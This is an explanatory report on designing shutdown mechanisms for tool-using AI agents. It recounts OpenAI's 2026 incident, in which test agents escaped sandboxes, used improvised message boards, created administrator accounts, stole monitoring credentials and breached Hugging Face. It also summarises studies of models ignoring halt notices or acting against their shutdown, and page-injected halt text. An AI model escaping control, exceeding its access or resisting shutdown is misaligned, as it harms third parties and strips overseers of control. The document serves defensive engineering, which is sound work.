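# Shutdown mechanisms for AI agents that act through tools: design, placement and trigger conditions

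## The parts of a tool-using agent and what "stopped" means

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools until a task is done. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies have halted dangerous systems, lists code, shells, file systems, browsers and outside services among these tools, and notes that a system with access to them takes actions that a chatbot only describes. Some agents propose each action for a person to approve. Others run continuously, and a person can only override them. The closer an agent is to running continuously, the more its operator needs a shutdown mechanism, which is a way to end the agent's effects on the world immediately and without relying on its cooperation.

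Lawmakers have begun to ask for such mechanisms. The EU AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system through a stop button or a similar procedure, and a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act reached the US Congress in July 2026. But Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. He also had two language models code some 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for one, while for informational and economic harms the gap was mostly legal. Coding by language models is weak evidence for an exact percentage, but it suggests an engineering gap for agents.

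### One tool call, from request to commit point

The model takes in text and puts out text, and everything that reaches the outside world passes through other parts. The harness is the software around the model that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a request in the model's output for the harness to run an operation, such as a database write or a payment. Credentials are the keys and tokens that a service checks before it accepts an operation. Often the harness or the tool holds them and the model never sees them. A sub-agent is a second model loop that the first agent starts, sometimes in a separate process with its own credentials. Queues hold work that one program has handed over and another has not yet picked up. Scheduled jobs run at a set time, whether or not the program that created them still exists.

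Take an agent that handles billing complaints, and a customer who has paid the same £40 invoice twice. The refund goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the complaint, the account's history and a description of the available tools.
2. The model outputs a structured request with the name of the refund tool, the number of the second payment and the amount.
3. The harness checks that the request is well formed and hands it to the refund tool, a short program that attaches the credential and sends the request to the payment provider.
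4. The provider checks the credential and the amount, and executes the refund.
5. The confirmation travels back through the tool to the harness, which adds it to the model's next input. The model then outputs a second request, for an e-mail to the customer.

An effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent, and here the first effect happens at step 4. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of the stop functions in six open-source agent frameworks, calls this moment the commit point, after which the tool can no longer revoke the effect by itself. Its examples are the hand-off of an e-mail for delivery and the request that captures a payment. An operator who intervenes before the commit point has nothing to repair, because only computation has taken place. After it, the operator needs a separate action, in this case charging the customer £40 again, which may fail and which the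 customer may dispute.

The commit point depends on the design of the tool and the service behind it. If the provider kept refunds pending for an hour and let the tool withdraw them, the commit point would come an hour later, giving the operator another hour to stop a refund.

### Why ending the process is not enough

The obvious way to stop the billing agent, ending the process in which its harness runs, stops the loop and the logging but does not cancel requests the agent has already sent. Suppose the operator does this between steps 3 and 4, after the refund request has gone out. The provider still executes the refund and the customer receives £40, but the confirmation goes to a program that no longer exists. The agent's log therefore shows a refund that it started and never finished. If someone reads that log and repeats the refund, the customer receives the £40 twice.

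Other parts can persist for longer after the process ends. If the agent had passed a disputed invoice to a sub-agent, the sub-agent keeps making calls unless the harness is designed to end its sub-agents when it ends. If the agent had scheduled a job to send late-payment notices at six in the evening, the job still sends them. Work in a queue stays there until the program that processes the queue picks it up, and that program may not be an agent.

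Khan's tests of released frameworks confirmed the simplest of these cases, in which tools take effect after the caller has already seen the run as cancelled. An opinion article in Gulf News makes the same point for managers. A payment instruction may remain active after the agent that sent it has stopped, and managers can mistake a quiet dashboard for the end of a problem while connected services are still working through earlier instructions. The article also relays August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that ending the agents' own processes may not be enough, so emergency controls may have to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models.

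### A definition by effects

A stop can therefore be defined as an intervention after which no further effect of the agents in scope reaches its commit point. The scope can be one call, one session, one agent, a fleet of agents, or every use of a model.

By this definition, an agent has stopped if all its tool calls fail, even if its model is still producing text, but it has not stopped if its process is dead and its refund is still in transit. An auditor can check this without consulting the agent by comparing the time of the stop with the times in the payment provider's ledger. Khan uses nearly the same rule for cancellation, which is that no further effect of the run may occur once the caller observes the stop. His rule covers only a single run, so an operator who adopts it has to check separately for jobs and sub-agents that no longer belong to that run.

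A stop reverses nothing. Changes that passed their commit points before it remain, and somebody has to find and correct them.

People use several neighbouring words as if they meant the same thing. They describe interventions that leave different things running.

| Intervention | What it does | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keeps pending tool calls waiting for a decision; reversible | The agent's access stays intact, and the decision may never come |
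| Cancellation | Tells a run to end | Calls already sent; sub-agents and jobs outside the run |
| Revocation | Takes away a credential or a permission | Requests that a service has already accepted; other credentials |
| Withdrawal of a model | Ends the provider's service of that model | Queued and scheduled work; copies that others operate |

A hold counts as a stop while it lasts, provided that it blocks every effect. Under Khan's terms, no effect under the hold's control executes between the pause and the decision, and an effect that the person rejects never executes. He deliberately does not guarantee that a decision will arrive, so a hold can keep a customer waiting indefinitely without breaking those terms. Cancellation and revocation are ways to stop an agent, and whether they achieve a stop depends on which effects they miss. If the operator revokes the refund credential, refunds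 end, but the e-mails continue.

Withdrawal is the bluntest of the four, and for most operators, someone else makes the decision. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone; Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. A firm running billing agents on Fable 5 would have lost its agents' next outputs on the day of the withdrawal, through no fault in its own system, but its queues and scheduled jobs could have kept running.

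### The stop categories for machines

Machine builders already have a vocabulary for the manner of stopping. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. A manual page by a robot maker, Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, and a support page by a maker of industrial controls, Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, agree on them:

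- Category 0 cuts the power to the actuators, the motors and drives that move the machine, immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control, with power on, and cuts the power once it stands still.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

An agent's tools and credentials correspond to the actuators, because the model can't act on anything without them. The counterpart of a category 0 stop is therefore to make every tool call fail immediately, whatever the model is doing. If an operator kills only the model while a queue program still holds a valid credential, that program can still make tool calls.

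Cutting off an agent immediately has a drawback that Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes for robots. In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path until it stands still. An agent under category 0 likewise breaks off wherever it is, perhaps partway through a job. The category 1 counterpart is a run-down, in which the agent receives no new tasks, a short list of finishing steps runs within a time limit, and then the operator removes all access. The category 2 counterpart is a hold, in which calls wait, credentials stay valid, and the harness keeps the session so that work can resume.

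The British edition of the IEC standard, *BS EN 60204-1:2018* (2018), lets an emergency stop be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment. The one exception is that where cutting the power would create additional risks, the machine may keep its power after a controlled stop if something monitors the standstill and removes the power when the standstill fails. The same reasoning suits agents. A hold is adequate for one doubtful refund, but in an emergency it leaves every credential live behind a single barrier, so the operator should either remove access as well or have a monitor that removes it as soon as one effect gets through. The standard also requires stop functions to override start functions. Server software that automatically restarts crashed programs would break that rule if it restarted a stopped agent.

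Opening a machine's main disconnecting switch achieves a category 0 stop in one movement, but an agent has no equivalent switch. Each of its credentials has to be disabled, and the operator has no switch that can stop a request another company has already accepted.

### Safe states

Cutting power can cause damage. Under the European Union's safety requirements for machinery, a lifting machine's load must neither creep dangerously nor fall freely when the power fails, and certain circuits may stay connected during isolation to hold parts or protect information. Perez notes that an abrupt stop in a process plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent. The EU AI Act's call for a system to "come to a halt in a safe state" reflects this concern, but Perez finds that the Act does not specify what counts as a safe state.

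For an agent, a safe state is one in which the work can be left for as long as people need to investigate without the harm growing. For example, an agent might move £500 from a customer's savings to the current account that pays the rent at midnight, using two calls, a debit and then a credit. If the operator stops the agent between the calls, the £500 is in neither account, and the rent payment fails unless someone acts before midnight. Stopping the agent one second later, after the credit, would have avoided this.

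The operator can let the credit through or reverse the debit, but either requires one more effect after the operator has acted. Strictly, a category 1 intervention becomes a stop only when its run-down ends, so the run-down needs a fixed list of steps and a deadline. A small conventional program should carry out those steps with its own credential, since the model's behaviour may be the reason for the stop. But if the agent is sending the £500 to a fraudster, completing the transfer causes the harm, so it is better to freeze the money halfway. The safe state therefore depends on both the tool and the reason for the stop, and the designer has to decide it for each tool.

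A component outside the agent that blocks its effects does not remove this problem. Khan built one, but expressly does not guarantee that it will complete or undo an operation that spans several steps. If the bank offers a transfer as a single operation that either completes fully or does nothing, the better remedy is to give the agent that tool and withhold the separate tools for its two halves.

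### Twenty billing agents

In a larger version of the refund example, a hypothetical company runs 20 billing agents that correct invoices, issue refunds and email customers. Each agent makes one write call (a tool call that has an effect) every three seconds, so together they make 400 a minute, or nearly seven a second.

If a call takes two seconds to travel from the harness to its commit point, about 13 calls are in transit at any moment (400 ÷ 60 × 2), and these will still take effect if the operator ends all 20 processes at once. Human delay allows far more writes. If someone takes five minutes to notice that the refunds are wrong, the agents will have made 2,000 writes, and a clerk who needs ten seconds to check each one will spend more than five and a half hours on them.

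Before anyone can design a stop for this fleet, somebody has to write down what there is to stop:

- every agent, every sub-agent it can start, and the machine and process in which each one runs
- every tool that has an effect, its commit point, the usual delay before that point, and whether the tool can withdraw a request during the delay
- every credential, which programs hold a copy, how long a service goes on accepting it after revocation, and whether an agent can create new ones
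- every place where work waits: queues, automatic retries, scheduled jobs, and standing instructions that an agent has left with an outside service
- every route to an effect that avoids the listed tools, such as a shell or a browser with a saved login
- every job that takes more than one call, and which of its halfway points would do harm if left overnight
- where the model runs, who can withdraw it, and what else in the company depends on it
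- an outside record for each kind of effect, such as the payment provider's ledger, that will show whether the effects have ended
- the people: the NCSC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, wants organisations to settle before deployment who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it

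## How long it took to stop OpenAI's test agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI had to work out what it needed to stop while its agents were still running. It was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The tests ran in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep the agents off the open internet. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

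OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026 that lists the alerts its staff received and the steps they took, many of them timed to the minute. An alert on 27 June pointed to ExploitGym, but OpenAI did not fully block the evaluation until 20 July. It shut down the last related model on 29 July.

### From the first sighting to the restart

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. The board was inside Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted so that isolated agents could install what they needed. OpenAI does not mention stopping any agents in response. It is more exact to say that one team knew in late May than that the company knew, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging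 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next incident, nearly six weeks later, were not aware of the board or of what it meant.

On 27 June a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a systematic search for open network connections, inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory both to leave messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop, and it continued. Two days later agents were executing their own commands inside Artifactory. Responders had noticed the port sweep and correctly identified its cause, although Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the company as having missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

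Responders first intervened after the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, kept its storage for the investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt Artifactory was online at 01:16 on 6 July (all times are UTC), less than five and a half hours after OpenAI opened the incident.

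Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's researchers then launched at least tens of thousands of agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a review for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The earliest runs in the reviewers' data began at about 21:00 on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had reached the public internet through the rebuilt service.

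### From the breach to the last shutdown

The agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, and by 16:07 they were running commands on one. OpenAI did not know this was happening. The attack mostly subsided at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process killed them, but could not identify it. Hugging Face itself locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

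Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not find evidence of its agents' part in the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

A separate alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials, at 12:03 on 19 July, led it there. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. They also took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

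OpenAI describes these further acts on 20 July:

- ending six pods (groups of software containers) that the agents had created
- disabling 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages
- removing 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created
- closing two of the routes by which agents had gained more access
- blocking ExploitGym from running at all and taking it off the index of evaluations
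- denying outbound network access, at first to every workload in the research environment
- blocking that environment's access to Artifactory

The models took longer to shut down. By 23 July staff reported that all workloads using the family of internal research models had shut down, and OpenAI locked away the weights (the numbers that make up a model). On 25 July it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) for the main model in the attack and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

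| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team's sighting, about 26 May | ExploitGym fully blocked, 20 July | 55 days |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | First data from Hugging Face, 11 July | 14 days |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | ExploitGym fully blocked, 20 July | 23 days |
| First data from Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | Credential alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Credential alert, 19 July, 12:03 | First runs stopped, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
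| Credential alert, 19 July | Last checkpoint shut down, 29 July | 10 days |

After correctly diagnosing the problem, OpenAI took 23 days to switch the evaluation off for good. The evaluation did not run continuously during that time. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations after the outage, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs it launched afterwards.

Even the shortest interval in the table, 5 hours and 34 minutes, would be ruinous for many businesses. In that time the 20 hypothetical billing agents, at a combined 400 writes a minute, would make about 133,600 writes.

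### Why the stop took so long

Four failures lengthened the delay, and a remedy for one would not have cured the others.

On 27 June the staff on call knew that agents were using a package store to communicate and to move through the network, but they had no rule for when to stop the agents and had to use their own judgement. OpenAI has not published their reasons, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains no employee's reasoning at all. A charitable guess is that a port sweep looked normal in a test of hacking skill. If so, the staff needed a rule based on where the agents were allowed to go, because behaviour that looks suspicious elsewhere is routine in such a test.

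A stop on 27 June would probably have ended the run before agents could execute commands in Artifactory. It would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI could still have launched the July runs, though it might have prompted a fuller investigation first. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, recommends setting thresholds for such behaviour in advance and attaching an action to each. OpenAI now plans triggers graded by severity, and expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

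The responders had no single control that stopped everything, so they had to act separately on runs, pods, repositories, accounts, network routes and the system that launches evaluations. A stop control could not have avoided some of this work, because it repaired damage already done. The 22 administrator accounts, for example, existed only because agents had already broken in. But ending the active runs and preventing new ones was in effect one decision, and OpenAI took from the evening of 19 July until some time on 20 July to carry it out. The company is now developing tools that would let responders halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task.

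**An incomplete inventory.** The last checkpoint was shut down six days after the report that every workload of the model family had shut down. OpenAI also does not explain what remained to be stopped on 25 July, though the statements for the two dates may cover different things. The last checkpoint may have gone unnoticed because it had little traffic, but an agent needs very little traffic to use a stolen credential.

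The inventory also lacked things earlier agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material in a readable part of Artifactory and used it to make themselves administrators. A list of running programs would not have included that key. Tracing the effects outside OpenAI took even longer. By the autumn, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức*, the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unusual agent activity, though this did not necessarily mean that agents had broken into their systems. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data and expected the search to take months.

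The restart came before anyone understood the cause. The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the weakness that responders had found. Rebuilding Artifactory also happened to erase the agents' message board, although the people in charge did not know that the board mattered. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had built another. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels. It had trained the main model during the weeks when the earlier board and the internet access were open, and rebuilding the server did not change what the model had learned.

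The OpenAI team that had seen the board in May already had the knowledge that could have delayed the restart. Jake Williams, an expert quoted by IANS, says OpenAI was negligent not to add monitoring once it knew that agents were targeting Artifactory. He is judging from the published report, without inside knowledge of the response. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Criteria for restarting would have had to cover why the agents were attacking Artifactory as well as how they got in.

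### The claim that current monitoring would have caught it

Before July, OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal deployments and the training of its most advanced models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that it did not cover every workload in which a model used tools. The alerts in June and July came from general security tools, which monitor network traffic and accounts. The monitors that check a model's reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct were not running in these evaluations.

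In its August report, OpenAI claims that its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI said in October that a replay of the recorded activity triggered an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

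The claim is retrospective and comes from OpenAI itself. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news article, nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also says it used hindsight to tune the monitor in its retrospective reviews to better recognise the behaviour seen in the incident. If the system in the replay had the same tuning, the replay shows that it can detect an attack its designers had already studied, which is easier than detecting a new attack.

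Thirty hours before the first data left Hugging Face is 22:38 on 9 July, which fits the night when an agent broke out of its sandbox and then reached the internet. But other agents had been reaching the internet through Artifactory since the first minutes of 8 July, so the replay's timing seems to start nearly two days after the first disallowed access that followed the restart.

If the July responders had been paged promptly, they would still have had to decide whether to stop the agents. The responders on 27 June also had an alert, and nobody decided to stop. OpenAI believes the warning would have given the July responders time to interrupt the agents, and 30 hours is ample if somebody decides to do so.

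A real case from September is better evidence than the replay, though it also comes from OpenAI. A model in training found a way onto the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to strengthen its safeguards. The two times measure how fast the company noticed the problem and do not include how long it took to stop the run.

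### What the outside reviewers could check

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They saw only one transcript from before Artifactory was rebuilt.

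Wijk and colleagues investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. Their investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation process or its planned remedies. They had therefore not agreed to examine the advice to let the run continue, even though the alert of 27 June falls within the official dates. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

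They also had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught those agents making errors and could not rule out deception.

Their work supports OpenAI's account of the restart on 7 July and of the days up to 13 July, when Hugging Face cut the agents off. OpenAI's own account is the only detailed one of its staff's decisions in May and June and of the shutdowns from 19 to 29 July.

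## Choosing where the stop acts

In July 2026, OpenAI's responders ended evaluation runs, deleted accounts, blocked network traffic and shut down models. Each measure acts at a different point between the model and the outside world, and each leaves something running. An operator who prepares a stop in advance can choose among six such points, from the inside out: the model, the harness loop, a gateway for tool calls, the credentials, the network, and the service that runs the model. Perez draws the boundaries a little differently, but his conclusion that a halt at one site does not stop the whole system holds for either list.

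A stop at the model is in-band, meaning it arrives as a message that the model has to process and follow. A stop at any of the other five sites can be out-of-band, meaning a mechanism the agent cannot alter enforces it, whatever the model outputs.

### Why an agent might accept a stop

An in-band stop is an instruction that the operator types into the conversation. It needs almost no engineering, but the agent can ignore it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a rational agent has any reason to comply.

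Their game has a robot and a person. The robot's goal is whatever is good for the person, but it is unsure how good its planned action would be. Write U for the action's value to the person, and E for an average over the robot's beliefs about U. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which is worth E[U].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
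- It can announce the action and wait. A person who knows U and decides rationally allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Suppose a billing agent has prepared a batch of refunds. It estimates that the batch is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, because another agent may already have paid these customers. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Waiting for a person to review the batch is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the person would block a bad batch. An agent with these beliefs would lose 6 on average by disabling its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the agent believes the action's value could be either positive or negative.

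An agent that is certain of U has no incentive to wait for the person's decision. If it is sure that U is +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10 as long as the person never errs, and the smallest doubt about the person makes acting the better choice. A person who wrongly blocks one good batch in twenty reduces the value of waiting to 9.5.

An unreliable person can also remove the agent's incentive to wait. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the batch is good or bad. In the original example, waiting is then worth 7 − 13e, which falls below 1, the value of acting, once e passes 46 per cent. That margin is wide, but it shrinks as the agent grows more confident that the batch is good. If the agent puts the chance of a good batch at 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so an error rate of 10 per cent is enough to make acting better.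 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. A clerk who has to judge 400 writes a minute is similarly unreliable.

Making the agent too uncertain, however, leads it to defer so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarises the result.

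The theorem covers an agent designed to pursue the person's interests and to treat the off switch as evidence about those interests. A language model's tendency to comply comes from its training, and nothing guarantees that the training produced such an agent. Perez cites three less encouraging theorems by Elliott Thornley, which show that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions of rationality will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something else they value to do so.

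### What safe interruptibility proves

An agent that learns by trial and reward may also learn from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it has more reason to stay indoors, which its designers did not intend.

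Their remedy has two parts. First, the interruption temporarily overrides the robot's choice of action, so the robot does not observe it as an event in its surroundings. Second, the learning rule must not be distorted by such overrides. Q-learning, a standard method, already meets this condition because it updates its estimates using the best next action available, whichever action the robot actually takes. Sarsa, another standard method, uses the action the robot took, so forced stops affect its estimates, but a simple modification corrects this.

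Orseau and Armstrong prove that an interrupted Q-learning agent will, in the long run, act as if nobody would interrupt it again. They assume that the designers specified the right reward, that the agent can reach any situation from any other, and that it keeps trying every action indefinitely.

Because of the last assumption, the proof lets some presses of the button fail. If every press worked from the start, the agent might never explore the situations in which people stop it. The chance that a press works therefore approaches 1 only over time. Under one of the paper's two schedules, with its constant set to 1, about 7 per cent of presses would still have no effect after a million steps.

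No operator could accept that in an emergency stop. The result matters mainly to people who train agents further on runs that a human interrupted, and it doesn't show whether an agent will obey a request to stop. The button in the proof overrides the agent and doesn't depend on its obedience, so it has to be built outside the part that learns.

### Telling a running agent to stop

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested how language models respond to a halt message in the middle of a task. The models had a harmless job, checking the health of a server by running commands on it and then writing a summary. After the first or second command, the harness delivered a notice that the operation had been halted and that the agent should issue no further commands. In half of these trials, the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, where a server could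 put it. In the other half, it appeared as a message in the conversation, as if someone had typed it.

The two OpenAI models in this test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, did not stop in any of 40 trials. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the job. They never mentioned the notice when it was in the command output. When it was in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 trials, sometimes with an apology in the summary, but only after finishing the task.

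Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, stopped in 16 of 20 trials on the same server with the notice in the command output. Munirathinam then tested six models on a simulated task, and they stopped in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, and no other model stopped in more than five of its 20.

How a model responds when it first connects is a poor guide to how it responds mid-task. Munirathinam also showed five models a notice at login that automated access was forbidden. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, GPT-4o in 15 of 20 trials and Gemini in 11, while Llama 3.3 mostly failed to register the notice. Yet GPT-4o-mini never stopped mid-task, and Gemini did better mid-task than at login.

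These are small samples from a preprint by one author, most of the models are old, and the tasks could do no damage. Ignoring an order found in command output can also be correct, because attackers plant instructions in the material that agents read. That reason does not apply to the messages in the conversation, which the models acknowledged. The rates will change with every new model, so an operator relying on an in-band stop would have to measure them again after each upgrade.

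In experiments on models from several companies, some models acted against their own shutdown to finish a task, even when instructed to allow it.

An agent can also obey a stop order from the wrong person. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges because a stranger told it to. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Anyone who can write to an agent's input can try to stop it, so the harness has to check who sent a stop order.

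### Halting an agent that someone else runs

A company may need to stop an agent that belongs to somebody else. The company cannot reach the agent's harness or credentials, but if the agent visits the company's website, the company controls part of what the model reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether text in a web page can halt a harmful agent.

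The benchmark gives web agents 550 harmful requests of eight kinds, including collecting personal data and scanning a site for weaknesses. The second page each agent opens contains text meant to halt it. Among agents that don't refuse the task on their own, the score counts how many stop as soon as they encounter the text, before taking any harmful action. Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of text and measured how each affected agents with legitimate tasks.

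| Text in the page | Harmful agents halted, average | Harmless tasks completed (78.66% without any text) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard, a hidden text that an automated search selected | 47.1% | 22.00% |
| A hand-written command to stop | 46.3% | 0.80% |
| A legal warning citing real statutes | 22.6% | 1.60% |
| A computer-optimised string of characters | 3.7% | 48.39% |

The best combination of model and text halted 98 per cent of harmful agents, but the average rate across all four texts ranged from 46.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 8.9 per cent for Google's Gemma 4. An attacker can also tell an agent in advance to ignore any halt signal in a page, and AutoGuard halted only 16.4 per cent of agents prepared this way.

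The more serious problem, shown in the right-hand column, is that the hand-written command stopped nearly every legitimate agent that read it. A shop that put it on every page would turn away its customers' agents along with the attackers. Lee and colleagues suggest using such text only where harm is concentrated, such as on payment pages and bulk exports. Their figures also apply only to agents that see the text, which excludes those that read only screenshots or never open the page. Most of the figures come from single runs, and the test of harmless tasks used only GPT-5.2.

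A third party has firmer controls on its own side of the connection, where it can refuse the agent's credential, close its account or block its address. Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents in July without their cooperation and without knowing whose they were. A payment provider could do the same to a fleet of billing agents that was sending it thousands of wrong refunds. Blocking agents this way protects only the party that does it, because the agents can still act elsewhere.

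### The harness loop

The harness runs the model's tool calls, so it can stop the agent by not running the next one. In the simulated task, Munirathinam also tested a piece of code in the harness that scanned each tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop when it found one. All 120 runs with a notice ended without another tool call, and the code ended none of the 60 runs without one. Munirathinam points out that the perfect score follows from the design, because the model never gets another turn after the notice. The test does show that the code worked unchanged with six models that call tools in different ways.

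Stopping the loop halts the agent before its next tool call, which for a billing agent is at most three seconds away. This interrupts the agent's current job but little else. The deployer (the company that puts the agent to work) usually controls the harness, but a deployer that rents a hosted agent depends on the vendor's stop function.

Stopping the harness can leave other activity running, including calls already sent, sub-agents in separate processes, and queued or scheduled jobs. Another machine may also restart the program. The harness must also be out of the agent's reach. If the agent can run shell commands on the machine that hosts its harness, it may be able to edit the stopping code or launch a second copy of itself, and then the stop is no longer out-of-band.

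### The tool gateway

A gateway is a separate program that receives tool calls from the harness, checks them and passes them on to the services that carry them out. If every write passes through the gateway, closing it stops all 20 billing agents, along with any sub-agents and queue programs that use it. The operator does not have to find their processes first. Only the 13 or so calls already in transit can still take effect.

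The gateway also lets the operator block only certain actions, such as refunds, while the agents keep reading invoices and answering customers. A false alarm then disrupts little work, which makes people more willing to use the stop early, when they only suspect a problem.

The model keeps running after the gateway closes, and it receives each refusal as a tool result. Perez warns that an agent's program may retry the call, substitute another tool or take another route. A billing agent that cannot issue a refund might use the invoice tool to credit the customer's account, which costs the company the same money. The operator therefore has to block tools by their effect, in this case every tool that can give money away. The agent may also be able to bypass the gateway altogether through a shell or a browser with a saved login.

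The deployer controls the gateway and can close it without asking anyone outside the company. Closing it also stops any other software that sends its calls through it, unless the gateway can distinguish between callers.

### The credentials

Revoking a credential moves the stop to the service that accepts the credential. A payment provider, for example, then refuses a refund request made with the revoked key, whether it comes from the agent, a sub-agent, a scheduled job or a thief with a copy of the key. This stops programs that nobody had listed and calls that bypass the gateway.

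Revoking credentials does not cancel requests that the service has already accepted, and it affects only the credentials somebody remembers to revoke. The UK's NCSC, in interim advice of 20 August 2026, tells organisations to include API keys (the keys programs use to call a service), delegated permissions, remote-login keys and open sessions when assessing the damage an agent could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. An agent that can create credentials can get around revocation altogether, as OpenAI's agents could have done with the administrator accounts they made for themselves.

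How quickly revoking an agent's access takes effect depends on the service. Some services check every request against a central list and refuse the agent's next one, while others keep accepting its token until it expires. The company's identity team may control revocation, or an outside provider may, and that provider's support desk may be closed at night.

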